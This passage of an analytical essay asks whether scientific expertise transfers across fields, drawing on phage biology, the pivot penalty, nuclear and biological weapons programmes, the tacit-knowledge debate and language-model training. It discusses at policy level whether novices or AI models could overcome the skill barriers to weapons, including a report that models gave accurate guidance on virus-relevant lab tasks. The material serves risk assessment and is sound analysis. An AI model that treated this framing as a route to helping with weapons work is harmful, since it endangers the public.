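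The experiment also gave a way to measure how often bacteria mutate. If the average culture has m mutations, the proportion of cultures with none should be e⁻ᵐ, so

m = −ln(29/87) = 1.10

Luria and Delbrück could not see mutations happen, but they could calculate the mutation rate from the number of dishes on which nothing grew. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria. After adjusting for their units of time, they calculated a rate of roughly 3 mutations per billion bacteria in each cycle of division.

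The statistical idea in Luria and Delbrück's work came from Luria, a doctor who had specialised in radiology and had picked up some physics in Fermi's group in Rome. The geneticist R. A. Fisher had applied statistics to heredity long before, so this kind of reasoning was not exclusive to physics, and Delbrück had been reading Fisher's book in Berlin. The work was therefore only partly a case of joining a physicist's statistics to a biologist's organism.

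Luria and Delbrück's choice of organism mattered as much as their mathematics, and it was partly lucky. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that the strain of bacteria Luria and Delbrück used had no working CRISPR-Cas system. Many other bacteria use such a system to acquire resistance after exposure to a virus, which would have made the results much harder to interpret. They could not have foreseen this problem, however good their statistics, because no one knew then that CRISPR existed.

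### A summer course as retraining

Luria thought that phage research would become important only if more people joined it, so in 1945 Delbrück organised a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, New York. The course ran every year for 26 years and trained well over 400 students, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). The students included biologists and biochemists as well as physicists, and ranged from new PhDs to established scientists such as Szilard.

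Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on arithmetic with large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. Physicists already had these skills, so the instructors could concentrate on skills the physicists lacked, such as growing bacteria, keeping them free of contamination and counting phages on a dish.

Delbrück had also made the field easier to enter. Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could rarely compare results. Delbrück persuaded them to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. A newcomer who had learned to handle these could repeat almost any experiment in the field and build on it.

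Of about 130 people who took the first ten phage courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück said that few students became phage workers, but that the course produced many people who could follow the research. Several weeks of practical teaching could evidently start a career in a young field, though Benzer's four years in other laboratories suggest that students still needed further training.

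### How much did physics itself contribute?

In 1968 a group of British experts said that molecular biology was based largely on the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics. The historian Robert Olby observes in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990) that they did not mention biology. Their description leaves out some of the most important work in the field. Oswald Avery and his colleagues, who found in the early 1940s that DNA could change the inherited traits of bacteria, were medical researchers. Delbrück described their result as a total shock.

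The ideas that physicists brought to biology were often wrong. Bohr's lecture had led Delbrück to hope that the study of life would reveal a paradox like those of quantum mechanics, but he never found one. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who unlike Crick never retrained as a biologist, presented Delbrück's early model of the gene to a wide audience in *What Is Life?* (1944). The book drew Crick and other physicists into biology. But according to *Deep Reads*, a survey of books on the history of molecular genetics, Max Perutz, who led the Cambridge protein group, said that the true parts of the book were not original and that most of the original parts were already known to be false.

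Evelyn Fox Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, treated the influence of physics on molecular biology as political as well as intellectual. Physics was then the most prestigious science, and its language and famous names gave authority to a new kind of biology. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, studied how the phage group grew from a few scattered researchers into an established field by recruiting students, collaborating and keeping in close contact. On his account, the group's organisation mattered as well as its members' knowledge of physics.

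Physics training gave these men advantages. They were comfortable with mathematics, looked for the simplest system that would answer a question, and were not discouraged by biology's complexity. The first two are domain-general skills like those that carried over in Schunn and Anderson's experiments. But they still had to learn biology, and they did best when they worked with someone who knew it.

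We can also learn very little from five successful careers about how often such moves succeed. Historians write about Crick because he succeeded. A physicist who spent three years on bacteria, discovered nothing and went back to teaching mechanics would not have become famous for it. If 20 physicists changed fields and made ten major discoveries between them, physics must have been excellent preparation, but if it took 2,000 physicists to make those ten discoveries, it may have been poor preparation that a few exceptional people overcame.

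The phage course is unusual because we know how many people took it, but not all were physicists and many did not intend to change fields. The record of whole groups is selective too. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, most close-knit groups of scientists that try to establish a new approach do not succeed.

### The pivot penalty

Studying very large numbers of papers, including forgotten ones, gives a better estimate of the penalty for changing subject. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) does this for nearly every field of science. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2025, covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents.

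They define a pivot as a move away from the subject of a researcher's earlier work, and measure its size by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with the journals the same person cited in the previous three years:

Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_prior) / (‖R_new‖ × ‖R_prior‖)

R_new lists how many times the new paper cites each journal, and R_prior lists the same counts for the earlier papers. The numerator multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. A pivot of 0 means the researcher cited the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 means every journal was new.

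Suppose a chemist's recent papers cited journal A 60 times and journal B 80 times. Her new paper cites journal B 30 times and journal C, which she has never cited before, 40 times. The top of the fraction is 80 × 30 = 2,400, because only journal B appears in both lists. The lengths are 100 and 50, so the fraction is 2,400 / 5,000 = 0.48 and the pivot is 0.52. This is a fairly ordinary change, since the median pivot in 2020 for papers on subjects other than COVID-19 was 0.60. Patents do not usually cite journals, so for them the researchers compared the technical categories of the earlier patents each one cited.

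Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the figures were 8.0% and 3.8%.

Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another, in case weaker researchers pivot more often. The papers in which a researcher pivoted least were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be high-impact than the same person's other work, and those in which they pivoted most were 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point gap is about three-quarters of the gap between different researchers' papers, so differences in ability can explain only a small part of the penalty. Larger pivots had less impact in 93% of the 154 scientific fields, and in most fields the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

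The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a strong reason to change subject. Scientists from many fields began to study the disease in 2020, and the median pivot for their papers on it was 0.82. The papers that took researchers furthest from their earlier work still had much less impact, even though the virus was new to everyone. Unlike virologists, newcomers from other fields had to learn how to study viruses as well as learning about this one.

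### Why do larger pivots have less impact?

Hill and colleagues tested several explanations for the penalty. One is that researchers lose the benefit of their reputation when they write for people who do not know them, but this does not seem to explain the whole penalty. Among papers that the same person published in the same journal at about the same time, where reputation should matter equally, the penalty was about 28% less steep, but most of it remained. It was also only slightly weaker for researchers at the start of their careers, who have little reputation to lose.

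Large pivots were even rarer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pivoting were a gamble that usually fails but occasionally produces a breakthrough.

Hill and colleagues found the most support for a lack of relevant expertise as the explanation. Influential papers mostly combine earlier work in familiar ways and add a few unusual combinations. Papers with large pivots had plenty of unusual combinations but few familiar ones. The researchers seem to have had new ideas without thoroughly knowing what specialists had already established. Similarly, Schraagen found that researchers working outside their area designed logical experiments with practical flaws.

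Researchers choose when to pivot, which makes it harder to tell whether pivoting itself lowers a paper's impact. People tend to continue work that is going well and abandon work that is not, so some papers with large pivots may come from people who were already in difficulty. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had an outside reason to move, such as the discovery that earlier findings in their area were unreliable. These researchers made unusually large pivots, and larger pivots were still associated with lower impact. This makes it more likely that moving away from familiar work causes the lower impact, though researchers still chose how far to move.

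A more basic criticism is that a citation count partly measures who an author knows and how many people work on the subject. Specialists read each other's papers, meet at conferences and cite colleagues they trust, so they may overlook an equally good paper by a stranger. Comparing papers in the same journal does not fully solve this, because its readers may still recognise some names and not others. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that *Nature* published the study alongside an editorial arguing that science should reward researchers for exploring new fields.

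Other measures suggest that academic reputation explains only part of the penalty. Later patents were 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest, and inventors looking for something useful have less reason to care about an author's standing among scientists. Judging by companies' share prices, patents with the largest pivots were also worth 29% less. This is weaker evidence about quality, since a company may profit less from an invention outside its usual business even if the invention is excellent. Together, the results point to a loss of quality, but they do not show how much of the citation gap it explains.

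The penalty is also compatible with Delbrück's career. The main measure compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so it mostly captures the drop in impact of the first papers after a move. By 1943 Delbrück had been publishing on phages for several years, and his paper with Luria would not have counted as a large pivot from physics. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty when they used all of a researcher's earlier work, but this does not show how people who stay in a new field eventually perform. Even the largest pivots still produced high-impact papers at nearly half the usual rate.

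### Outsiders who solve posted problems

Outsiders seem to have an advantage on InnoCentive, a website where firms offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems that their own laboratories have not solved. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 of these problems, which had attracted more than 12,000 scientists. People who submitted solutions rated how far the problem was from their own field, and those who rated it further away were more likely to win.

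For example, in a later contest on the site, an institute in Alaska wanted to stop recovered oil from becoming too thick to pump out of barges in the cold. The winner, a chemist named John Davis, knew that builders keep concrete liquid by vibrating it, and suggested doing the same with the oil. Few people would have made this connection, but a public contest can succeed if just one entrant does.

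The arithmetic favours contests that attract many people. If each of n people independently has a probability p of finding a solution, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 200 people each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, but a person hired at random from the group would still fail 99% of the time.

This does not explain why an individual outsider who submitted a solution was more likely to win than an insider who did. Several features of the contests probably contributed:

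- The firm had usually tried the obvious approaches already, so an insider was likely to suggest something that had failed.
- The firm had stated the problem clearly and in isolation, so outsiders did not need to know which question was worth asking.
- People entered only if they thought they had an answer. A biologist with nothing to offer on a polymer problem would not have submitted anything, and so would not have counted as an unsuccessful outsider.
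- The firm tested or judged the solutions itself, and it did so without knowing who had submitted them.

In an earlier analysis of the same contests, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues reported that nearly three-quarters of the winners had based their submissions at least partly on existing solutions. These winners recognised that a method they knew well from their own field would work on a problem in another, without having mastered the other field. Still, only about 30% of the problems received a winning solution.

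The contests and the pivot study therefore measure different things. Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who had to choose a question, carry out the work and convince specialists that it mattered. The contests left most of this to the firm and asked outsiders for the one part they might do better. An outsider's success in a contest is good evidence that fresh ideas can be valuable, but weak evidence that the same person could run a whole project in the field. (The next section looks at physicists who had to design a weapon with no experience of weapons work.)

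### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones, who also worked on the pivot study, has proposed a reason why changing fields is becoming harder. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that each generation of researchers has to learn more than the last before adding anything new. Researchers can study for longer, specialise more narrowly, or do both, but narrower specialists need larger teams to cover the same ground.

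A simplified version of the argument needs only three quantities. Suppose that each topic takes D years to learn, a researcher can spend E years learning, and a project requires knowledge of s topics. Then:

topics per person = E / D

people needed = s ÷ (E / D) = sD / E

If a topic takes three years to learn and people study for six, each person can learn two topics, and a project that involves four topics needs two people. If each topic takes six years, each person can learn only one, and the project needs four people. To keep the team at two, each person would have to study for 12 years, which would use up much of their working life.

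Jones tested the idea with records of US inventors. Inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, the number of inventors per patent was growing by about 17% per decade, and inventors were becoming less likely to switch between technical areas. Each trend could have another cause. For example, cheaper communication makes large teams easier to run, and customs about who gets credit may have changed. But Jones also found that inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams in areas where new patents built on a greater depth of earlier ones, a pattern that other explanations do not obviously predict.

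The burden of knowledge would also explain why Delbrück failed with fruit flies and succeeded with phages. Phage genetics did not exist yet, so he did not have 30 years of results to learn. A physicist who entered the field now would find more than 80 years of results, and a summer course would cover much less of what specialists know. The burden of knowledge also fits the finding that the penalty for pivoting has grown over time, although that growth could partly reflect changes in how scientists publish and cite.

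The theory concerns the time people need to learn, so it may not apply in the same way to AI systems that have read the literature of many fields, as a later section discusses. Teamwork reduces how much each person has to learn. Delbrück, a physicist, could leave the experiments of 1943 to Luria, a microbiologist. But a physicist in such a partnership still needs to know enough biology to recognise what his partner can do and which of his own ideas will be useful. Delbrück had spent several years learning that much before he and Luria began.

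## Has general scientific training been enough to build weapons?

Delbrück could choose an area of biology that a newcomer could learn in a few years. Scientists who join a weapons programme have less choice, because a government sets the problem and keeps most earlier results secret. None of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs had worked on one before, so general training can be enough to start with. Later programmes show more clearly what else people needed and how long they took to acquire it.

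### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any other country that might follow. In the spring of 1964 the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn whether such a country could design a weapon without access to secret information. The laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn (National Security Archive, 2025). A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

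The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they had to work from published sources and avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because the members' facial expressions might have revealed which ideas were good. Their design had to be powerful enough that a few such weapons would give a small nation more influence abroad.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" of the design followed in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after briefing officials around the country. Dobson said that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

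Dobson and Selden were task experts in Schunn and Anderson's sense, trained researchers working outside their own area. The task experts in Schraagen's cola study produced logical designs with practical flaws. Dobson and Selden apparently overcame such flaws, but they had three years instead of 15 minutes, and they could read whatever they found they needed.

But they were not typical physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory selected its researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, and could read 20 years of open literature on related subjects that the wartime scientists did not have.

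One team's result can't show how often such teams would succeed. Even if only one team in four were capable of it, an experiment with one team would have a 25% chance of success. Outsiders can't check the verdict either, because the government still withholds the report's main conclusions. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the physicists' confidence in their design, and that two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique of it. In *Weekly document 8* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein also doubts the result, though he calls his view a hunch. He thinks three physicists who were more senior, had relevant experience and knew some engineering and chemistry might have had a better chance.

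The experiment also stopped at a design on paper, so nobody had to produce nuclear material, make the parts or assemble them safely. The report assumed that the country had suitable factories and laboratories, and estimated that the plant for producing the material would cost $60 million and employ several hundred people. Wellerstein considers designing a bomb on paper trivial compared with this work.

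The physicists' inexperience of real weapons programmes may have shown even in their work on paper. They knew of two basic types of weapon and chose the more difficult one, partly because the problem appealed to them more. Eby and Germain remarked that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a government might have preferred quick results.

### From 43 people to 3,000

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing and making nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing or from one another. Their study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists greatly underestimated how hard it would be to build a bomb.

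In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced scientists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join because he thought the job would be easy once someone else had produced the nuclear material. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

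Part of this growth came from a decision to purify material at Los Alamos instead of elsewhere. But most of the unexpected work was in engineering, metallurgy, chemistry and other subjects outside nuclear physics. One central problem was in the physics of fluids, and the physicists' early attempts at it were too mathematical to be much use. They made better progress after Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluids, arrived and gave them an intuitive understanding of the problem.

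Some skills did carry over from distant fields. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. Dennis adds in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that many American physicists of the time had built radios as a hobby, so they could already solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults in electronic equipment. These are clear cases of identical elements, because work on the bomb required the same practical skills, though not the entomologist's knowledge of insects.

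Los Alamos therefore shows what general scientific training could achieve when a government brought together thousands of people with different training, gave them nearly unlimited money and let them collaborate for over two years, but it is not evidence that a few good physicists could have done the same.

### Judgement learned by apprenticeship

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who by the 1980s used computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers said they still could not rely on these programs alone. The calculations left out some of the physics, and a prediction of a weapon's power counted as good if it came within 25% of the measured result. Designers needed judgement to decide which parts of a calculation to trust.

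According to the designers, a newcomer with a background in relevant physics took about five years to become useful and up to ten to train fully. One estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues, who reviewed their proposals and rejected most of them. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not.

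Many of the laboratory staff who said that only experience with real explosions could produce good designers had an interest in saying so, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the claim was an argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the computer programs.

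A second limitation is that the designers mostly worked on advanced weapons, in which small errors could cause failure. Older and cruder designs tolerated more error, so the five to ten years of training may be weak evidence of the minimum skill a new programme would need.

Livermore's early record is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it first seems. The laboratory opened in 1952 with a core of about 40 people from the University of California, including some 20 physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. They had full access to the documents at Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed badly, their third was a disappointment, and they did not have a successful test until 1955. Dennis takes this as a sign that competent people could not make a weapon from documents alone. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first designs used a new approach,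 so the experienced designers at Los Alamos might have failed with it too.

### Copying a bomb took longer than inventing one

If written knowledge were enough, countries that began with another country's plans should have worked much faster than the Americans did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared what is known about the later national programmes to see whether this happened.

| Country | Start of programme to first test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
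|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the American bomb, obtained by spying |
| United Kingdom | 1947–1952 | 5 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No known help with design |
| China | About 1955–1964 | 9 | Soviet training of engineers, but little help with design |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American bomb but had to repeat much of the original work. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, recalled that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He had asked for 70 people but needed many times that number, including senior engineers, because physicists knew too little about manufacturing. In 1944, British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952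 it had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

The table can't show how much of each delay was due to missing tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out. Every country also had the enormous industrial task of producing its own nuclear material, and some had far more money and urgency than others. First-hand experience was not the deciding factor, since Britain had it and was still slower than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. Britain was probably slower because it had fewer resources and because other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

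Iraq's nuclear programme is more informative about skill. It began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a thorough literature search, and equipment bought from Western companies, but it had not produced a weapon when war ended it in 1991. An Israeli air raid had set it back severely in 1981 by destroying its main reactor. Inspectors who later examined the programme also found a shortage of skilled people, and buying equipment had not given the Iraqis the skill to use it.

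However, the first tests in all five countries succeeded. The Americans were the first to build a bomb, and the Soviet, French and Chinese teams had no significant personal contact with anyone who had designed one. Well-trained scientists could evidently recreate the missing knowledge if they had enough time, colleagues and money. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it.

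The skill a task requires can also fall over time. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually needed someone who had worked with its inventor in Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the country's best experimental physicists, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a company can buy a particle accelerator. A standard method of copying DNA once worked only for technicians with what Dennis calls "golden hands", but machines now do it routinely.

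MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that determined amateurs might build a nuclear weapon despite the need for skill. In a newspaper article the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that nothing in their research ruled out people putting together a crude device fairly quickly if they were willing to take short cuts. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent.

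This is compatible with the Nth Country Experiment. Dobson and Selden showed that able newcomers could probably work out a basic design from the literature, but the national programmes still had much practical work to do after that stage. Frank, who had supervised the experiment, similarly told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider real understanding much harder to pass on.

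### Five biological weapons programmes

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concluded that biological weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely meet expectations. She compared five programmes and interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet ones. Many people assume that a country or group lacks only the knowledge to build such weapons, because they need no rare nuclear material, but she disputes that this knowledge is easy to get. Other scholars reviewed her evidence in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), and she replied.

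| Programme | Expertise | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Low priority, repeated reorganisation, rivalry between services | Working weapons, which did not suit the military |
| Soviet Union | Strong, but damaged by political purges of biologists | Very large, scattered and secretive, with constant political interference | Working weapons, but failure to develop more advanced ones |
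| Iraq | Fairly strong at first | Party loyalists replaced many scientists; fear and interruptions | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Limited | A director free of supervision, who used the programme for personal gain | No weapon capable of mass casualties |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group | Limited | Secrecy and no support from a state | No working biological weapon |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives several reasons why experience in civilian biology transfers poorly to weapons work. Living organisms are less predictable than nuclear materials because they change and react to small differences in handling. Scientists therefore adapt standard procedures to their own laboratory, but they rarely write the changes down, and published articles leave most of them out. She cites an influenza study that took ten years of preparation and four years of research but filled only eight journal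 pages.

She also finds that specialists in one branch of biology, such as virology, can't easily work in another, such as biochemistry. This resembles the findings on doctors, who are much better with diseases they have seen. She places most of the difficulty in turning a harmful organism into a reliable weapon, which depends on several specialities at once and has little counterpart in civilian research. Obtaining the organism is, in her account, neither very expensive nor very hard. In a 2024 interview summarised by George Mason University, where she teaches, she said that even a comprehensive understanding of civilian uses does not translate easily into weapons expertise.

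Scientists usually fill such gaps by talking to people who have solved similar problems, as researchers did in the laboratories Dunbar studied. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secret programmes obstruct this kind of learning. Managers who fear discovery spread the work over distant sites, tell each team little about the others, and choose staff for loyalty instead of skill. When they move the work, they may lose what people learned at the old site. Both superpowers had long delays when they moved work between facilities, and Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

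Fear makes matters worse, because people hide their mistakes. Scientists in the Soviet programme sometimes faked results. Trial and error can't work if reporting a failure is dangerous. In Ericsson's terms, these scientists lost the feedback that makes practice useful.

### Did missing expertise cause the failures?

Five programmes are a small and unusual sample. Historians know about them through defectors, inspections, trials or released records, so a well-run secret programme would be less likely to appear in the comparison. States ran four of the five, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the only independent group, Aum Shinrikyo, had the money and stability to operate rather like a state.

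The definition of success matters too. She counts a programme as successful if it produced a weapon that could cause mass casualties when delivered, so she leaves out a religious group in Oregon that deliberately spread food poisoning in 1984, because it contaminated only a small area. This is reasonable in a study of weapons of mass destruction, but it excludes one of the few cases in which amateurs achieved something close to what they intended.

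Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, argues that the lethal organism accidentally released from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. At the time, the Soviet military was still years away from the weapon it wanted. Armies need weapons that are predictable, can be aimed and do not harm their own troops. A group that only wanted to kill many people might need much less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the accident involved an unfinished product and not a weapon. She is right, but Hymans's point matters more for assessing the risk of terrorism, because failure to meet a military standard is weak evidence that a programme could not have caused a disaster.

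It is also hard to separate the effect of missing expertise from the effects of poor management and weak motives. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains a programme's results by three internal factors (how it organises work, its management style and its social setting) and five external ones, including foreign help, political priority and money. With only five cases, it is hard to tell how much any one of these eight factors contributed, and harder still if they interact, as she says they do and as seems likely.

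Iraq began with reasonably good scientists and drove many of them out, so its failure is better evidence about the regime than about whether those scientists could have adapted. The American programme had excellent scientists, but its leaders gave it little priority. The director of South Africa's programme was enriching himself. According to Hymans, the programme's main assigned task was to supply weapons for assassinations, which it did. We can't conclude that its scientists were unable to build something they weren't seriously trying to build.

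Hymans and another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, also wondered how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if it was as badly run as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. Hymans suggested that its size let scientists escape political control, which Iraqi scientists could not do. She answered that Soviet scientists were far from independent, and that South African scientists had complete freedom and still failed. She attributes the Soviet successes to a few capable directors who protected their staff and used the country's earlier research.

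A fair test of general scientific training would need a well-managed, well-funded group of able civilian biologists who were determined to succeed. None of the five programmes had such a group. Los Alamos met the same conditions, except that its scientists worked on nuclear weapons rather than biological ones, and they succeeded within three years. Living organisms may be harder to work with than nuclear materials, but the contrast suggests that organisation explains much of the difference in results.

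Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence counts strongly against the idea that any trained biologist could quickly build a biological weapon by reading the literature, since programmes with thousands of trained people struggled for decades to meet their aims. It is much weaker evidence that a small, capable group could not cause mass casualties.

### Can people write tacit knowledge down?

Recent critics argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) tried to identify what makes a technical project succeed. They examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, along with past efforts to document the production of viruses. They concluded that a language model can describe the elements of success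 in words. On this view, what looks like a single skill is a collection of smaller ones, many of which can be learned from a clear explanation.

The chick-sexing case supports this, since a page of instructions gave novices a skill that supposedly took many hours to acquire. But Brent and McKelvey chose the Norwegian because he succeeded, just as historians of molecular biology write about Crick because he did. We would need to know how many people with similar plans gave up, injured themselves or were caught. The Norwegian also worked with chemicals, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is specifically about living organisms.

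Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three language models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task relevant to producing dangerous viruses. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Their conversations are good evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge and could put it into words. To show that a novice could carry out the instructions, someone would have to watch novices try. (A later section looks at experiments that did this with harmless materials.)

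Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, make a narrower argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026). Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They think people apply the term "tacit knowledge" to everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. They arrange these skills by how long each takes to learn.

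| Skill | Example | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Measuring small volumes, keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure | Completing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Noticing contamination or a poor yield | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting for different equipment or scale | Months to years |
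| Diagnosing new failures | Finding the cause of a problem that no manual covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree that novices are held back by their lack of expert judgement, which often takes years of practice with a mentor to develop. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Many people have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems.

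The figures show that ordinary people can learn bench skills, but they are weaker evidence that someone could complete a long project alone. Most students work in equipped laboratories, on procedures their teachers have already tested, with someone nearby who can tell them what went wrong.

This help can matter more than the difficulty of any one step. Suppose that an ordinary laboratory project has ten steps, and a beginner has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten without an error is

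0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

If the beginner notices every failure and can repeat each step once, the chance of success at each step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing the project rises to

0.99¹⁰ = 0.90

A beginner who can't tell that a step has failed gains nothing from the chance to repeat it. Whether basic manual skill is enough may therefore depend on the two middle skills in SecureBio's table, recognising common failures and adapting a procedure. Jia and colleagues think a novice can learn the first within months, partly because manuals describe the usual problems and how to fix them.

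### Where the two sides disagree on fact

Both sides accept that some skills take years to learn and others can be learned quickly, so they agree on more than the phrase "the myth of tacit knowledge" suggests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself distinguishes know-how that people could put into words from know-how they can acquire only through long collaboration.

Researchers disagree about which skills a dangerous project needs. Jia and colleagues discuss whether novices could carry out laboratory procedures for producing a pathogen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied whole programmes that had to produce an agent, turn it into a weapon and show that the weapon worked, and she found most of the difficulty in the later stages. Both could be right about the work they describe, because an attacker who could do great harm without the later stages would avoid many of the obstacles she found.

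Brent and McKelvey also disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about how much good written guidance can replace a teacher. Brent and McKelvey think that a language model can explain most of what a person needs to know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases suggest that instructions often fail when one laboratory passes them to another, even if both teams are experienced. However, those teams were using fixed documents, which can't answer questions about an unexpected result. A colleague can answer them, and so can a language model, at least in words. Nobody in the historical programmes had a language model, so those programmes provide no evidence about how much one would help.

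## Does skill spread more widely in language models than in people?

Human experts are narrow for several reasons, and only some of them apply to a language model. These reasons help predict what should happen when a developer trains a model in one subject and tests it in another. Researchers have run many such experiments, mostly by training models on mathematics.

### Which causes of human narrowness apply to a model?

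Time is the most obvious limit on a person, since nobody can put thousands of hours of practice into every field. A developer can run thousands of a model's attempts in parallel. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 200 rounds, with 16 attempts at each of 512 mathematics problems per round. That makes about 1.6 million attempts, which would take a person more than 270,000 hours at ten minutes each.

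Models' practice is also uneven across subjects, but because they run short of problems that a computer can mark, not because they lack time. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a public collection of training problems in six subjects. They kept only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions after removing those that were duplicated, unsuitable, too easy, or hard to mark reliably. In mathematics they kept 54,400 of 162,000.

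Memory limits language models less than it limits people. A chess master takes years to store tens of thousands of patterns, while pre-training gives a model material from every science. But new training can damage a model's old skills, because it adjusts the same internal numbers that hold what the model has already learned. AI researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is a cause of narrowness that people mostly don't share, since a chess master who takes up chemistry does not forget the rules of chess.

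The burden of knowledge should also limit models less than people. People have to learn one topic after another, while pre-training covers all topics at once, as far as people have written about them.

A language model that has practised only mathematics has already read about virology. This makes it very different from the researchers in Hill and colleagues' study of pivots, such as a physicist who began to work on COVID-19 in 2020 and may never have opened a virology textbook. If the model's virology score rises after more practice in mathematics, the mathematics need not have taught it any virology.

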